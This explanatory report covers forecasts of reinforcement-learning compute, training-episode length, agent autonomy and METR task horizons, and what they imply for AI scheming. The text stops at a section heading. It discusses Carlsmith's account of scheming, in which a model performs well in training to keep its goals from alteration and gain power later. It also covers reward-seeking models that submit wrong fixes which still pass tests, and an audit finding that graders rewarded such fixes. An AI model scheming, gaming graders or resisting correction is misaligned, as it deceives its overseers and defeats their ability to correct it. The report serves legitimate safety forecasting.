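# Forecasts of reinforcement learning scale and task length in AI agents, and what they imply for scheming

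## How agents are trained, and which quantities are being forecast

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or operate other software. It takes one action after another until it finishes a task or someone stops it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make agents in two broad stages. Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, companies have put more and more computation into RL and have moved from mathematics problems towards longer tasks in software and office work. Forecasters disagree about how far these trends will go by the end of the 2020s. These forecasts interest AI safety researchers, some of whom argue that enough training of this kind could produce a model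 that performs well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers measure the computation used in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. After pretraining, a model can continue a half-written program plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to diagnose and fix a program that fails.

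The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, combined the two stages. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion weights, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then ran RL on coding tasks. In a trial on a smaller model, the Cursor team found that better text prediction before RL was associated with higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps, so pretraining still matters when RL follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise states that improvements across the field come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, while more computation in initial training continues to help.

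### One step of reinforcement learning

Take a single coding task. A program has a bug, a short report describes it, and some automated tests fail now but should pass once the bug is gone. An RL environment is a simulated workplace with its tasks and a grader. Here the workplace is a copy of the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, with a terminal and an editing tool, and the grader is a script that runs the tests. (Usage varies. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, found the line between "environment" and "task" fuzzy.)

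The model lists the files, opens a few, changes a line, runs the program, gets an error, changes another line and submits. The grader then runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The whole attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is one episode, also called a rollout. The reward is called an outcome reward because it depends on the final result, not the steps that led to it. The model earns 1 whether it goes straight to the bug or stumbles on the fix after forty false starts, and it earns 0 if a typing error in the last line makes the tests fail, even if everything else was right.

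A single score is hard to interpret, because a 1 may only mean that the task was easy. Developers therefore run the same task several times from the same starting point and compare the attempts. The number of attempts is called the group size. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight in *LEGO-RL*, a training system for coding agents. If two of the eight attempts pass, the group's average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The algorithm then makes the tokens that the model produced in the two successes somewhat more probable, and those in the six failures somewhat less probable, in proportion to these distances. Each training step covers a batch of tasks, and Du and colleagues took 126 steps.

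This comparison comes from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method is attractive because, as *RM-R1* (2025) explains, the group's average replaces a separate estimate of how well an attempt should go. Developers have modified the method. Du and colleagues divide each attempt's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Cursor omits the division because its rewards also reflect qualities such as style and brevity, and dividing would magnify tiny differences between equally correct attempts.

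If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is common. When Du and colleagues screened their candidate tasks with four attempts each, the screening model never solved 72.7% of them and always solved 13.4%. Training on a random sample from that pool did not improve performance on tasks outside it, but training on tasks of medium difficulty did. As a model improves, its developer must therefore keep finding harder tasks to continue training it.

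The update also reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 coding tasks that had already passed the usual check that the tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes and ran the real grader on them. On 5,351 tasks, about 30%, a wrong fix earned full reward. The audit relied on a language model's judgment of what each bug report required, so the exact share is open to dispute, but training on such tasks reinforces some wrong fixes as strongly as correct ones.

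### Compute, episode length and autonomy

Forecasts of RL concern three quantities, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

RL compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to generate episodes and update the model. It is roughly the number of episodes, times the tokens per episode, times the FLOP per token. Forecasters often express it as the RL compute share, which is RL compute divided by the compute used to pretrain the same model.

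Episode length is the size of one training episode, measured in tokens, tool calls or clock time (a tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command). It can change even when the tasks stay the same. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average episode grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens over a fixed pool of tasks, as the model began to examine more files before its first edit and reread its work afterwards. These episodes were still short, averaging about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues capped episodes at 131,072 tokens and 100 turns, where a turn is one response from the model together with the tool calls it makes. An episode can continue past such caps if the model summarizes its progress. Cursor's model can write a summary, clear its memory and continue from the summary, several times in one episode. The final reward then applies to everything the model wrote during the episode,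 including the summaries.

Autonomy is how long a model works without human intervention. It describes how a model is used, not how it is trained, so it depends on the users as well as the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic concedes that clock time is an imperfect measure, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts interventions instead. It looked at tasks that agents completed successfully for OpenAI's own researchers, and over half of those that would take a person four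 to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

RL compute, episode length and autonomy can change separately, as an invented example shows. A company trains its agent on 10,000 bug-fixing tasks, with eight attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of four billion tokens. The next year it wants to spend ten times as much on training. It could use 100,000 tasks of the same kind, which would raise RL compute tenfold and leave episode length unchanged. Or it could keep 10,000 tasks but make each ten times as long, for example by asking for a whole new feature instead of a bug fix. That would raise episode length tenfold and RL compute by somewhat more than tenfold, since each token takes more compute to process when there is more text before it. Neither option by itself changes the agent's autonomy, which stays at five minutes if customers keep checking its work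 every five minutes.

Autonomy can also rise without new training. In Anthropic's data, autonomy grew smoothly across model releases, whereas growth driven purely by better models should have come in jumps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more independence than people allowed them.

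### Task horizon

Forecasters mostly rely on the task horizon to measure what a model can do, since none of the quantities above measures that. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The paper came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

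Human working time gives very different tasks a common scale. Ordinary benchmarks lack one, so a score of 70% on one set of problems cannot be compared with a score of 40% on another. Models also soon come close to the maximum score on each benchmark, after which it cannot measure further progress. At the bottom of METR's original scale, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Near the top, writing custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

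METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, ran each model on each task several times, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The fit gives β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is ½.

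A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Combining short tasks does not make a long one, and METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A horizon also does not measure autonomy. Anthropic pointed out that METR's estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, is not directly comparable to the longest working stretches in Claude Code, which last roughly 42 minutes. METR's estimate is in hours of human labour, and its test has no user present to interrupt the agent.

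Human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly do some work that would take people extremely long. Human times also depend on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the usual chart.

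### Scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the standard account of the worry about hidden motives. Scheming means performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A model that does this must have situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model and whether it is being trained, tested or used. It must also have a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the current training episode ends. Finally, it must judge that scoring well now will help it or other AI systems gain power that serves this goal.

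A reward-seeking model aims for a high score on the current episode, whether or not it does the task as intended. In the coding example, it would submit a fix it knew was wrong if the fix passed the tests. A schemer might submit the same fix, but because a good score protects its goals from alteration or makes its release more likely. A third model might just want the bug fixed. On a task with a sound grader, all three could submit identical code, and the outcome reward would not distinguish them.

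Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise, which may be longer than the unit engineers call an episode. In Cursor's chains of summaries, for example, the reward at the end of the chain applies to every stretch between summaries, so the model has an incentive in each stretch to care about the next. Treating each stretch as a separate episode would miss that incentive.

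Carlsmith thinks models trained to pursue long-term aims are more likely to develop beyond-episode goals, and he names training on shorter tasks as one possible way to reduce the risk. If he is right, a forecast of when training episodes will last days or months is also a forecast of when one condition for scheming will become easier to meet.

### Where forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree about whether RL compute can keep growing faster than pretraining compute once the two are about equal, or must then slow to the pace at which companies add chips. They also disagree about how much the extra compute will improve performance. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that performance levels off at different ceilings under different training recipes, and that running a poor recipe for longer does not raise its ceiling. Forecasters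 also differ on whether task horizons will continue their past trend, and on whether a longer horizon requires longer training episodes.

Long episodes are difficult to train on because a day-long attempt may end in a single pass or fail. *SPROUT* (2026) observes that one minor error can invalidate an entire attempt at a long coding task. It is unclear whether training on long episodes is worth the cost, or whether anyone can build enough good environments for it, which Barber and Denain describe as a key bottleneck.

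Safety restrictions have recently become another source of uncertainty. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure systems. Within a week the number of processors allotted to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so restricting one model may have little effect on total RL compute. The remaining dispute is whether any of these growth curves can predict when scheming will emerge, or whether that depends on features of training that compute and episode length do not capture.

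## The view that reinforcement learning will grow a thousandfold and reach month-long tasks

People who expect very large growth point to how little companies spent on RL when the first reasoning models appeared. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", and that companies were working very quickly to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he knew the plans of at least one of those companies.

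### What Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2025

Amodei reasoned from a pattern he and his colleagues had documented, in which performance improves smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 percentage points, so the early gains are cheap. He placed RL near the start of its curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three more tenfold steps, or a thousandfold increase. He did not expect cheaper methods to hold spending down, because companies put whatever they save into training better models.

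Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* drew a similar conclusion from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. By an outside estimate, its RL stage had cost only about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining, so RL budgets could grow by "another few orders of magnitude". In a later analysis, Epoch AI converted Amodei's "hundreds of millions" of dollars into more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also cautioned that he was presumably guessing at other companies' spending, and that his figures of $100,000 and $1 million may not describe any real model.

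OpenAI had already taken one of these steps. It said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the RL stage alone.

In a May 2025 talk, published in Chinese translation as *九年內實現AGI?* (Roberts, 2025), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts described the company's aim of using far more compute for RL than for pretraining. He showed a chart of the compute behind successive models. GPT-4o used only pretraining, o1 added some RL, o3 used perhaps a little more, and a later model used far more RL than pretraining. Roberts contrasted this with a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which shows pretraining as a large cake and RL as the cherry on top, and said he wanted a cherry big enough to crush the cake.

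Roberts said the chart was schematic, so it is evidence of little beyond OpenAI's intentions. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, reprinted the chart a month later with the caption "Where the labs want to go". They reported that companies were generally still spending little on RL compared with pretraining.

Roberts ended by forecasting that in about nine years a model could make a discovery on the scale of general relativity, which took Einstein eight years. At the time of the forecast, models could do tasks of about an hour, and that length was doubling every seven months, so it would reach roughly eight years after sixteen doublings. That comes to 65,536 hours, or about seven and a half years of work without a break. At 2,000 working hours a year, fourteen doublings would be enough, and the date would move up by about a year. Roberts warned that predictions in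 AI are always wrong, and he did not claim that OpenAI would train models on eight-year tasks.

### The Mechanize estimate

These statements don't include an estimate of how much training material that much RL would need. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) tried to estimate this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. The three had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. They measure training material by how long people would take to do the same tasks, counting each task once no matter how many times the model attempts it.

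They start from DeepSeek-R1, which they say DeepSeek trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If each takes a person five minutes, that makes

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3,000,000 minutes ≈ 6 years

They put R1's RL compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the size of a leading company's pretraining run. The second figure is a thousand times the first, so

6 years × 1,000 = 6,000 years

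They round this up to about 10,000 years, which they think is probably the right order of magnitude.

The multiplication by a thousand depends on the group size and the number of epochs, or passes through the whole set of tasks, staying as they were for R1. If a developer doubled the group size, the same compute would need only half as many tasks. Barnett and colleagues state this assumption and say they have little data on it.

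They also depend on the compute per minute of human work staying the same, which is a larger assumption. If a future model used ten times as many FLOP per token as R1, the whole budget would cover about 600 years of tasks. According to Epoch AI's account, R1 generated about two trillion tokens in RL, or nearly 700,000 for every minute of human work, counting all attempts. At that rate, the attempts at one project that takes a person a working month would produce almost seven billion tokens. But if agents need far fewer tokens per human minute on long projects than R1 used on mathematics, a developer would need far more than 10,000 years of tasks to use up the compute.

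The inputs are also uncertain. The five minutes is an assumption. The figure for R1's compute is an outside estimate that Erdil made himself while he was at Epoch AI, and it is also the basis for the $1 million mentioned above. The years count all 24 hours of each day, so six of them are about 25 working years and 10,000 are about 44,000. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with Windows Server 2008 and the video game *GTA V*, each of which took roughly 10,000 years of human effort. If those are ordinary working years, the training material would amount to about four such projects.

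The estimate also doesn't specify how long the tasks are. Ten thousand years could consist of a billion five-minute problems or half a million projects that each take a working month. Both would cost the same by this estimate, but only the second would involve training on long tasks.

Barnett and colleagues emphasize the variety of training tasks more than their length. Before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, developers usually adapted a model to each narrow task separately. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples because OpenAI had trained it on text that would have taken people tens of thousands of years to write. They argue that RL is still at the earlier stage, with developers training on a small number of environments and performance falling quickly outside them. They expect that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt to entirely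 new tasks. They base this prediction on the history of pretraining and report no experiment of their own.

They add that RL on this scale would improve models significantly without raising overall costs much. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because an RL run as large as the pretraining run doubles the compute used to train the model unless the developer cuts pretraining.

### Replication training

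Ten thousand years of tasks is far too much to write by hand. Pretraining didn't have this problem because people had already written the books and web pages it used. Barnett and colleagues think existing software can serve RL in the same way, through a method they call replication training.

In a replication task, the model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves exactly like the original. The grader checks the model's program against the original, called the reference implementation. Early tasks might involve small command-line tools for obscure kinds of encryption. Later ones could involve websites, professional software and games, or single features of them. A developer could keep making tasks harder by choosing bigger programs, without inventing new problems or asking experts to judge the answers.

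Month-long projects are among the harder tasks. Copying a 10,000-line encryption tool, for example, would take a human developer a month, and it requires following long instructions exactly, noticing one's own earlier mistakes and working steadily. Barnett and colleagues think current models are weak at these skills, and that requiring an exact match would reward them directly. They do not say how many tokens or hours an episode would last for a model. But if the only reward came when the copy was complete, the whole project would be one episode, and the model would have an incentive from the first line to care about a result that would take a human a month to reach.

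They concede that good tests are hard to write and take a lot of engineering. A grader can compare two programs only on the inputs someone thought to try, so a copy that fails on other inputs still earns full reward. Liu and colleagues' audit found the same problem in much smaller coding tasks. They also concede that replication is somewhat artificial, since programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly, except when a company rewrites an old system. They doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of work. It might produce systems that can build complex software from a precise design but cannot manage a project or plan well outside software. They see it as a step toward some later method.

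Mechanize sells the RL environments that the industry will need if this argument is right. Building them is its core business, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*, and the essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build more. That is a reason to check the estimate, which is fairly easy because the essay shows every step. The founders forecast a thousandfold increase in RL, but they don't predict full automation by 2030. Barnett expects AI to take 10 to 20 years to be able to do any job at a computer, and Besiroglu and Erdil expect 20 to 30.

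### Why companies would pay for it

Agents bring in a great deal of money, which is probably the best argument that companies will keep spending. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it released Claude Code, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, its spending on computing fell from 251% of sales to 48%. By the end of October 2026, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, a billion-dollar RL run, which Amodei described as an ambition in January 2025, would cost less than a week's revenue. The company had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

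These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, and the commitments cover running models for customers as well as training them. The closest figure for spending on agents alone comes from Jellyfish, which makes analytics tools for software teams. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek*, Jellyfish found that customers' spending on coding agents had grown tenfold since the start of 2026 and reached about 2% of their engineering costs. Someone who expects large growth would point to the other 98%, much of which presumably pays salaries for work that takes weeks or months. Some of that money could go to agents if they could do that work.

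Demand may not keep growing at this pace. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate, and Hindustan Times reports that some companies are limiting what their engineers spend.

AI companies also use their own agents. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the value of the company's internal use of Claude had grown more than 250-fold since January, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

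OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Moving from intern to researcher probably means handling projects that last for months and deciding what to try next. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote for its researchers. The 2028 target gives OpenAI an obvious reason to train on longer tasks, but when it set out the goal, it didn't say how long its training tasks would be.

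### Which premises rest on measurements

Published training results give this view some support. OpenAI's charts for o1 show scores on a mathematics competition rising by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in training compute. DeepSeek published a similar curve for R1, and Epoch AI concluded that RL seems to scale much as pretraining does, at least in mathematics and coding. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* made the stronger claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from later training alone. If that is right, RL produced large gains without larger pretraining runs. Those gains could still have come from better methods and training tasks rather than more compute, a possibility Epoch AI had raised in 2025.

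The thousandfold forecast extrapolates those curves, and the idea that enough variety will make RL general rests on the analogy with GPT-3. The prediction of training on month-long projects has the least evidence. Patel and Kourabi, who are otherwise enthusiastic about RL, point out that longer tasks slow every round of training. Computer-use tasks can already run for several hours, and the simulated machines and browser connections have to keep working the whole time.

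RL compute could also grow enormously without long tasks. In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, Morris (2025) calls scaling many environments at once "messy and complicated" and proposes instead using RL to train models to reason about the next token in ordinary web text. Web text is plentiful and each attempt could be short, so a company might spend the billions of dollars Amodei describes on episodes that last only a few minutes.

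## The view that growth slows once reinforcement learning matches pretraining

RL had room to grow a thousandfold in 2025 mainly because companies were spending so little on it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, argued in May 2025 that this room would soon run out. A company can multiply a small budget item by ten without much affecting the total, but once that item takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

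Josh You considered what would happen if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace based on OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 in four months. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so RL would catch up with them, "perhaps within a year", and then slow to their pace. He thought progress in reasoning models might slow at that point too. Tenfold growth every three to five months multiplies compute by between about 250 and 10,000 in a year. At fourfold a year, a single tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

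### When reinforcement learning would catch up

Josh You drew one possible path on a chart but gave no formula. The date follows from four numbers: RL compute at the start (R₀), the compute of the largest training runs at the start (F₀), the number of months in which RL compute grows tenfold (d), and the fourfold yearly growth of the largest runs. After t months,

RL compute = R₀ × 10^(t/d)

largest runs = F₀ × 4^(t/12)

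The two are equal when

t = log₁₀(F₀ / R₀) ÷ (1/d − log₁₀(4)/12)

For January 2025, this calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as R₀. It uses 10²⁶ FLOP as F₀, a level that xAI's Grok 3 had passed, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. F₀/R₀ is about 167, and its logarithm is 2.22.

Tenfold every 3 months: t = 2.22 ÷ (0.333 − 0.050) ≈ 8 months

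Tenfold every 5 months: t = 2.22 ÷ (0.200 − 0.050) ≈ 15 months

RL would therefore catch up with pretraining between September 2025 and April 2026. These dates are calculated from Josh You's inputs. He did not publish them, but they roughly agree with his remark that the two would probably converge by 2026. Both dates have now passed, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell whether he was right.

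The starting figure is uncertain because OpenAI had not said how much RL compute o1 used, but an error there would change the forecast little. If the true figure was ten times higher, RL would match pretraining about three and a half to seven months sooner. The growth rate matters far more, and Josh You inferred it from a single pair of models. If RL compute grew only tenfold a year, it would take about five and a half years to match pretraining.

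Catching up with the largest runs is also different from reaching an RL compute share of one. R1's share was already about 20%, because DeepSeek had pretrained its base model with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Five times as much RL would have brought the share to one. A richer company could reach a share of one on a small model and still be able to scale RL much further, so a high share doesn't by itself show that a company has reached its limit.

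Counting in FLOP also understates how much hardware RL occupies. During much of an RL run, the model is writing out its attempts, which chips do less efficiently than processing existing text. In its estimates of company spending on research and training, Epoch AI assumed that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15–35%. Near the middle of these ranges, RL needs about twice the chip time for the same number of FLOP, so it would occupy as much hardware as the largest runs a month or two before it matched them in FLOP.

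### How firm the ceiling is

A company can use more compute for RL than for pretraining, as Dan Roberts said OpenAI wanted to do. It can free up compute by running RL on an older pretrained model instead of making a new one. But shifting the budget can increase RL compute only by a limited amount. If a company that splits its training compute equally moves to 90% RL and 10% pretraining, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rises from 1 to 9, but RL compute itself grows by a factor of only 1.8. Even giving up pretraining altogether would only double RL compute, which is about a month's growth at the early pace. To increase RL compute further, the company must buy more chips or take them from other work, such as serving customers.

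The ceiling is compatible with the thousandfold increase that Barnett and colleagues forecast, so the disagreement is mainly about the years after 2026. On the assumptions above, the largest runs would reach the size Barnett and colleagues had in mind, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around May 2026, and RL would have matched them by then. Another thousandfold increase would take about five years at fourfold a year.

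The ceiling also affects episode length, because longer episodes use more RL compute. While RL compute grows 250-fold a year, a company can make its episodes ten times longer and still run many more of them. Once growth slows to fourfold a year, making episodes ten times longer over the year means running at least 60% fewer of them, assuming the model stays the same size. The company could still train on very long tasks, but it would have to give up a lot of practice on shorter ones.

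### Why progress could continue, or stall earlier

Progress need not slow as much as compute growth. Josh You noted that models could keep improving quickly if most of the gains so far came from better data and algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was a small part of a model's cost. Epoch AI thinks better methods and more varied tasks have probably raised the return on RL compute since then, and it is wary of the philosopher Toby Ord's much lower estimate of that return. A company that uses half its training compute for RL also has far more to gain from making RL efficient.

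Models can also do better by working longer on each task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they used on any task in training. That would let a company raise performance without a larger RL run, although someone has to pay for the extra compute on every task.

But RL might stall before it reaches the ceiling. Josh You warned that companies might not find, write or generate enough hard and varied problems. They may also need many side experiments to learn which problems and reward methods work, and those experiments take chips from the main run. He expected this overhead to shrink somewhat as the methods matured. If it doesn't, RL will not scale as far as the calculation suggests.

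He was also unsure how well RL would work outside mathematics and coding, where answers are harder to check. The Decoder saw some promise in Deep Research, an OpenAI tool built on a version of o3. Chetan Rane, head of product for RL environments at the data company Scale AI, was more guarded. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but that it has fundamental limits. His opinion is weak evidence, because Scale AI can sell more environments if each kind of task needs its own. Still, RL had grown from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months, so doubts about transfer had not deterred its customers.

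### Whether the budget itself can keep growing

Fourfold yearly growth depends on companies spending more each year. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimated that the computing speed of the largest training systems rises about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while better chips raise computing speed per dollar only about 1.4-fold a year. Higher spending accounts for the rest. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and he estimated that one would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI became much more capable first.

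If spending stops rising, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement remains. Nesov calculated that repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. A commenter on his post, who counted chip production instead of dollars, expected about 1.56-fold a year, still far below fourfold. The limit on RL growth would fall too, and at 1.4-fold a year a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years instead of five.

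Nesov's 2028 system looks more affordable now than it did when he wrote. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to more than six times its cost, although they also cover serving customers. Physical supply may be the tighter limit. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can't keep growing fourfold a year on that supply unless they use a larger share of the chips or run longer. Construction is also slow. Epoch AI put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion data centre at four to five years and estimated that a major chip factory upgrade takes about two years.

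### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

In forum comments, Nesov has argued that the rapid growth of RL is a one-time gain, not a lasting trend. On this view, companies had neglected RL and could scale it up very quickly, roughly between 2025 and 2027. Progress then returns to the pace that total compute allows, starting from a higher level. He estimated that if the acceleration from RL stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend in task horizons forward by less than a year.

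Suppose task horizons normally double every seven months, but double every four months during the one year in which RL catches up. They double three times that year, which would normally take 21 months. When the old pace returns, models stay nine months ahead of the old trend, but their lead stops growing. A forecaster who extrapolated from that year alone would wrongly expect horizons to keep doubling every four months.

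The best reply comes from an argument against a different view. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was answering people who expected better RL environments to push progress above its trend. He pointed out that the trend already consists of many such advances, each of which seems huge to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them. Companies also keep moving effort to whatever works best, so when one method yields less they turn to another.

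If Greenblatt is right, progress need not slow when the one-time gain from RL ends, because the seven-month pace in the example may itself be the sum of many one-time gains. His reply depends on new advances continuing to arrive, and he accepts that they might run out. It also concerns what models can do, not how developers train them. Some new method could keep task horizons rising while RL compute grew only fourfold a year or less. Rising task horizons would then be weaker support than they might seem for arguments about scheming that rest on the amount of RL.

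A slowdown could also take years to show. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Nesov noted that Anthropic had needed a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's earlier chatbots, and that arguably no other company had caught up before RL took over. He expected companies to need about two years, until 2026 or 2027, to learn to do RL well. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought that even if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn to use the compute they already have. So a year or two of steady progress after RL caught up with pretraining would not refute the one-time-gain view.

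## The view that task horizons will keep to their existing trend

In September 2025, Greenblatt pointed out that the trend already includes many large advances, which counts against a sudden leap as well as a stall. He thought companies had been improving their RL environments all along, and that this already accounted for much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He thought they might reasonably spend a billion dollars on better environments, but he still expected no jump.

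He accepts that some advances break the trend. Over roughly 20 years he counted perhaps two: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition model AlexNet, and, less certainly, the scaling of pretraining, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1. That suggests about one a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or every twenty. He thought RL had probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but not enough to count as another such advance. At the start of that year he had given some weight to a larger effect, but later judged that he had been too optimistic.

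### The counterarguments Greenblatt considered

Greenblatt argued that the net gain from better environments would be small, even though companies may have only just begun to take them seriously and most of the benefit may lie ahead, because the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as useful. A jump would require good environments to be both largely untapped and a much better use of money than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence for that.

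Models might also start building their own environments, with each generation helping to train a better one. Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of good environments. If so, a model would need an 80% task horizon of at least 24 hours to do most of the work alone. He expected models to reach that horizon in about three years. Long before that, models would be helping people build mediocre environments, so he expected any effect to grow gradually.

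Other people blamed botched training runs and expected a burst of progress once companies fixed them. Greenblatt found it hard to imagine that the fixes would raise effective compute more than fourfold, because a company with a failing run can work at a quarter of the scale until it solves the problem. He estimated that a fourfold gain was worth only about half a year of progress. There were also rumours that OpenAI had found a much better way to check answers, which had helped a model reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that this method was worth less than three months of progress in software work, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it.

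His argument depends on companies continuing to expand. He thinks they keep finding new advances because their effort grows exponentially, so if that growth stops, his argument gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. He also allows that the curve could be steeper than an exponential.

Extrapolating the trend, he expected that in three years, by about September 2028, models would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. This is a forecast of what models can do, and it does not require training episodes nearly that long. GPT-5, then the newest model on METR's chart, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 73 times as long, so reaching it takes a little over six doublings. Doing that in 36 months requires a doubling every 5.8 months, slightly faster than the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and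 colleagues had found.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

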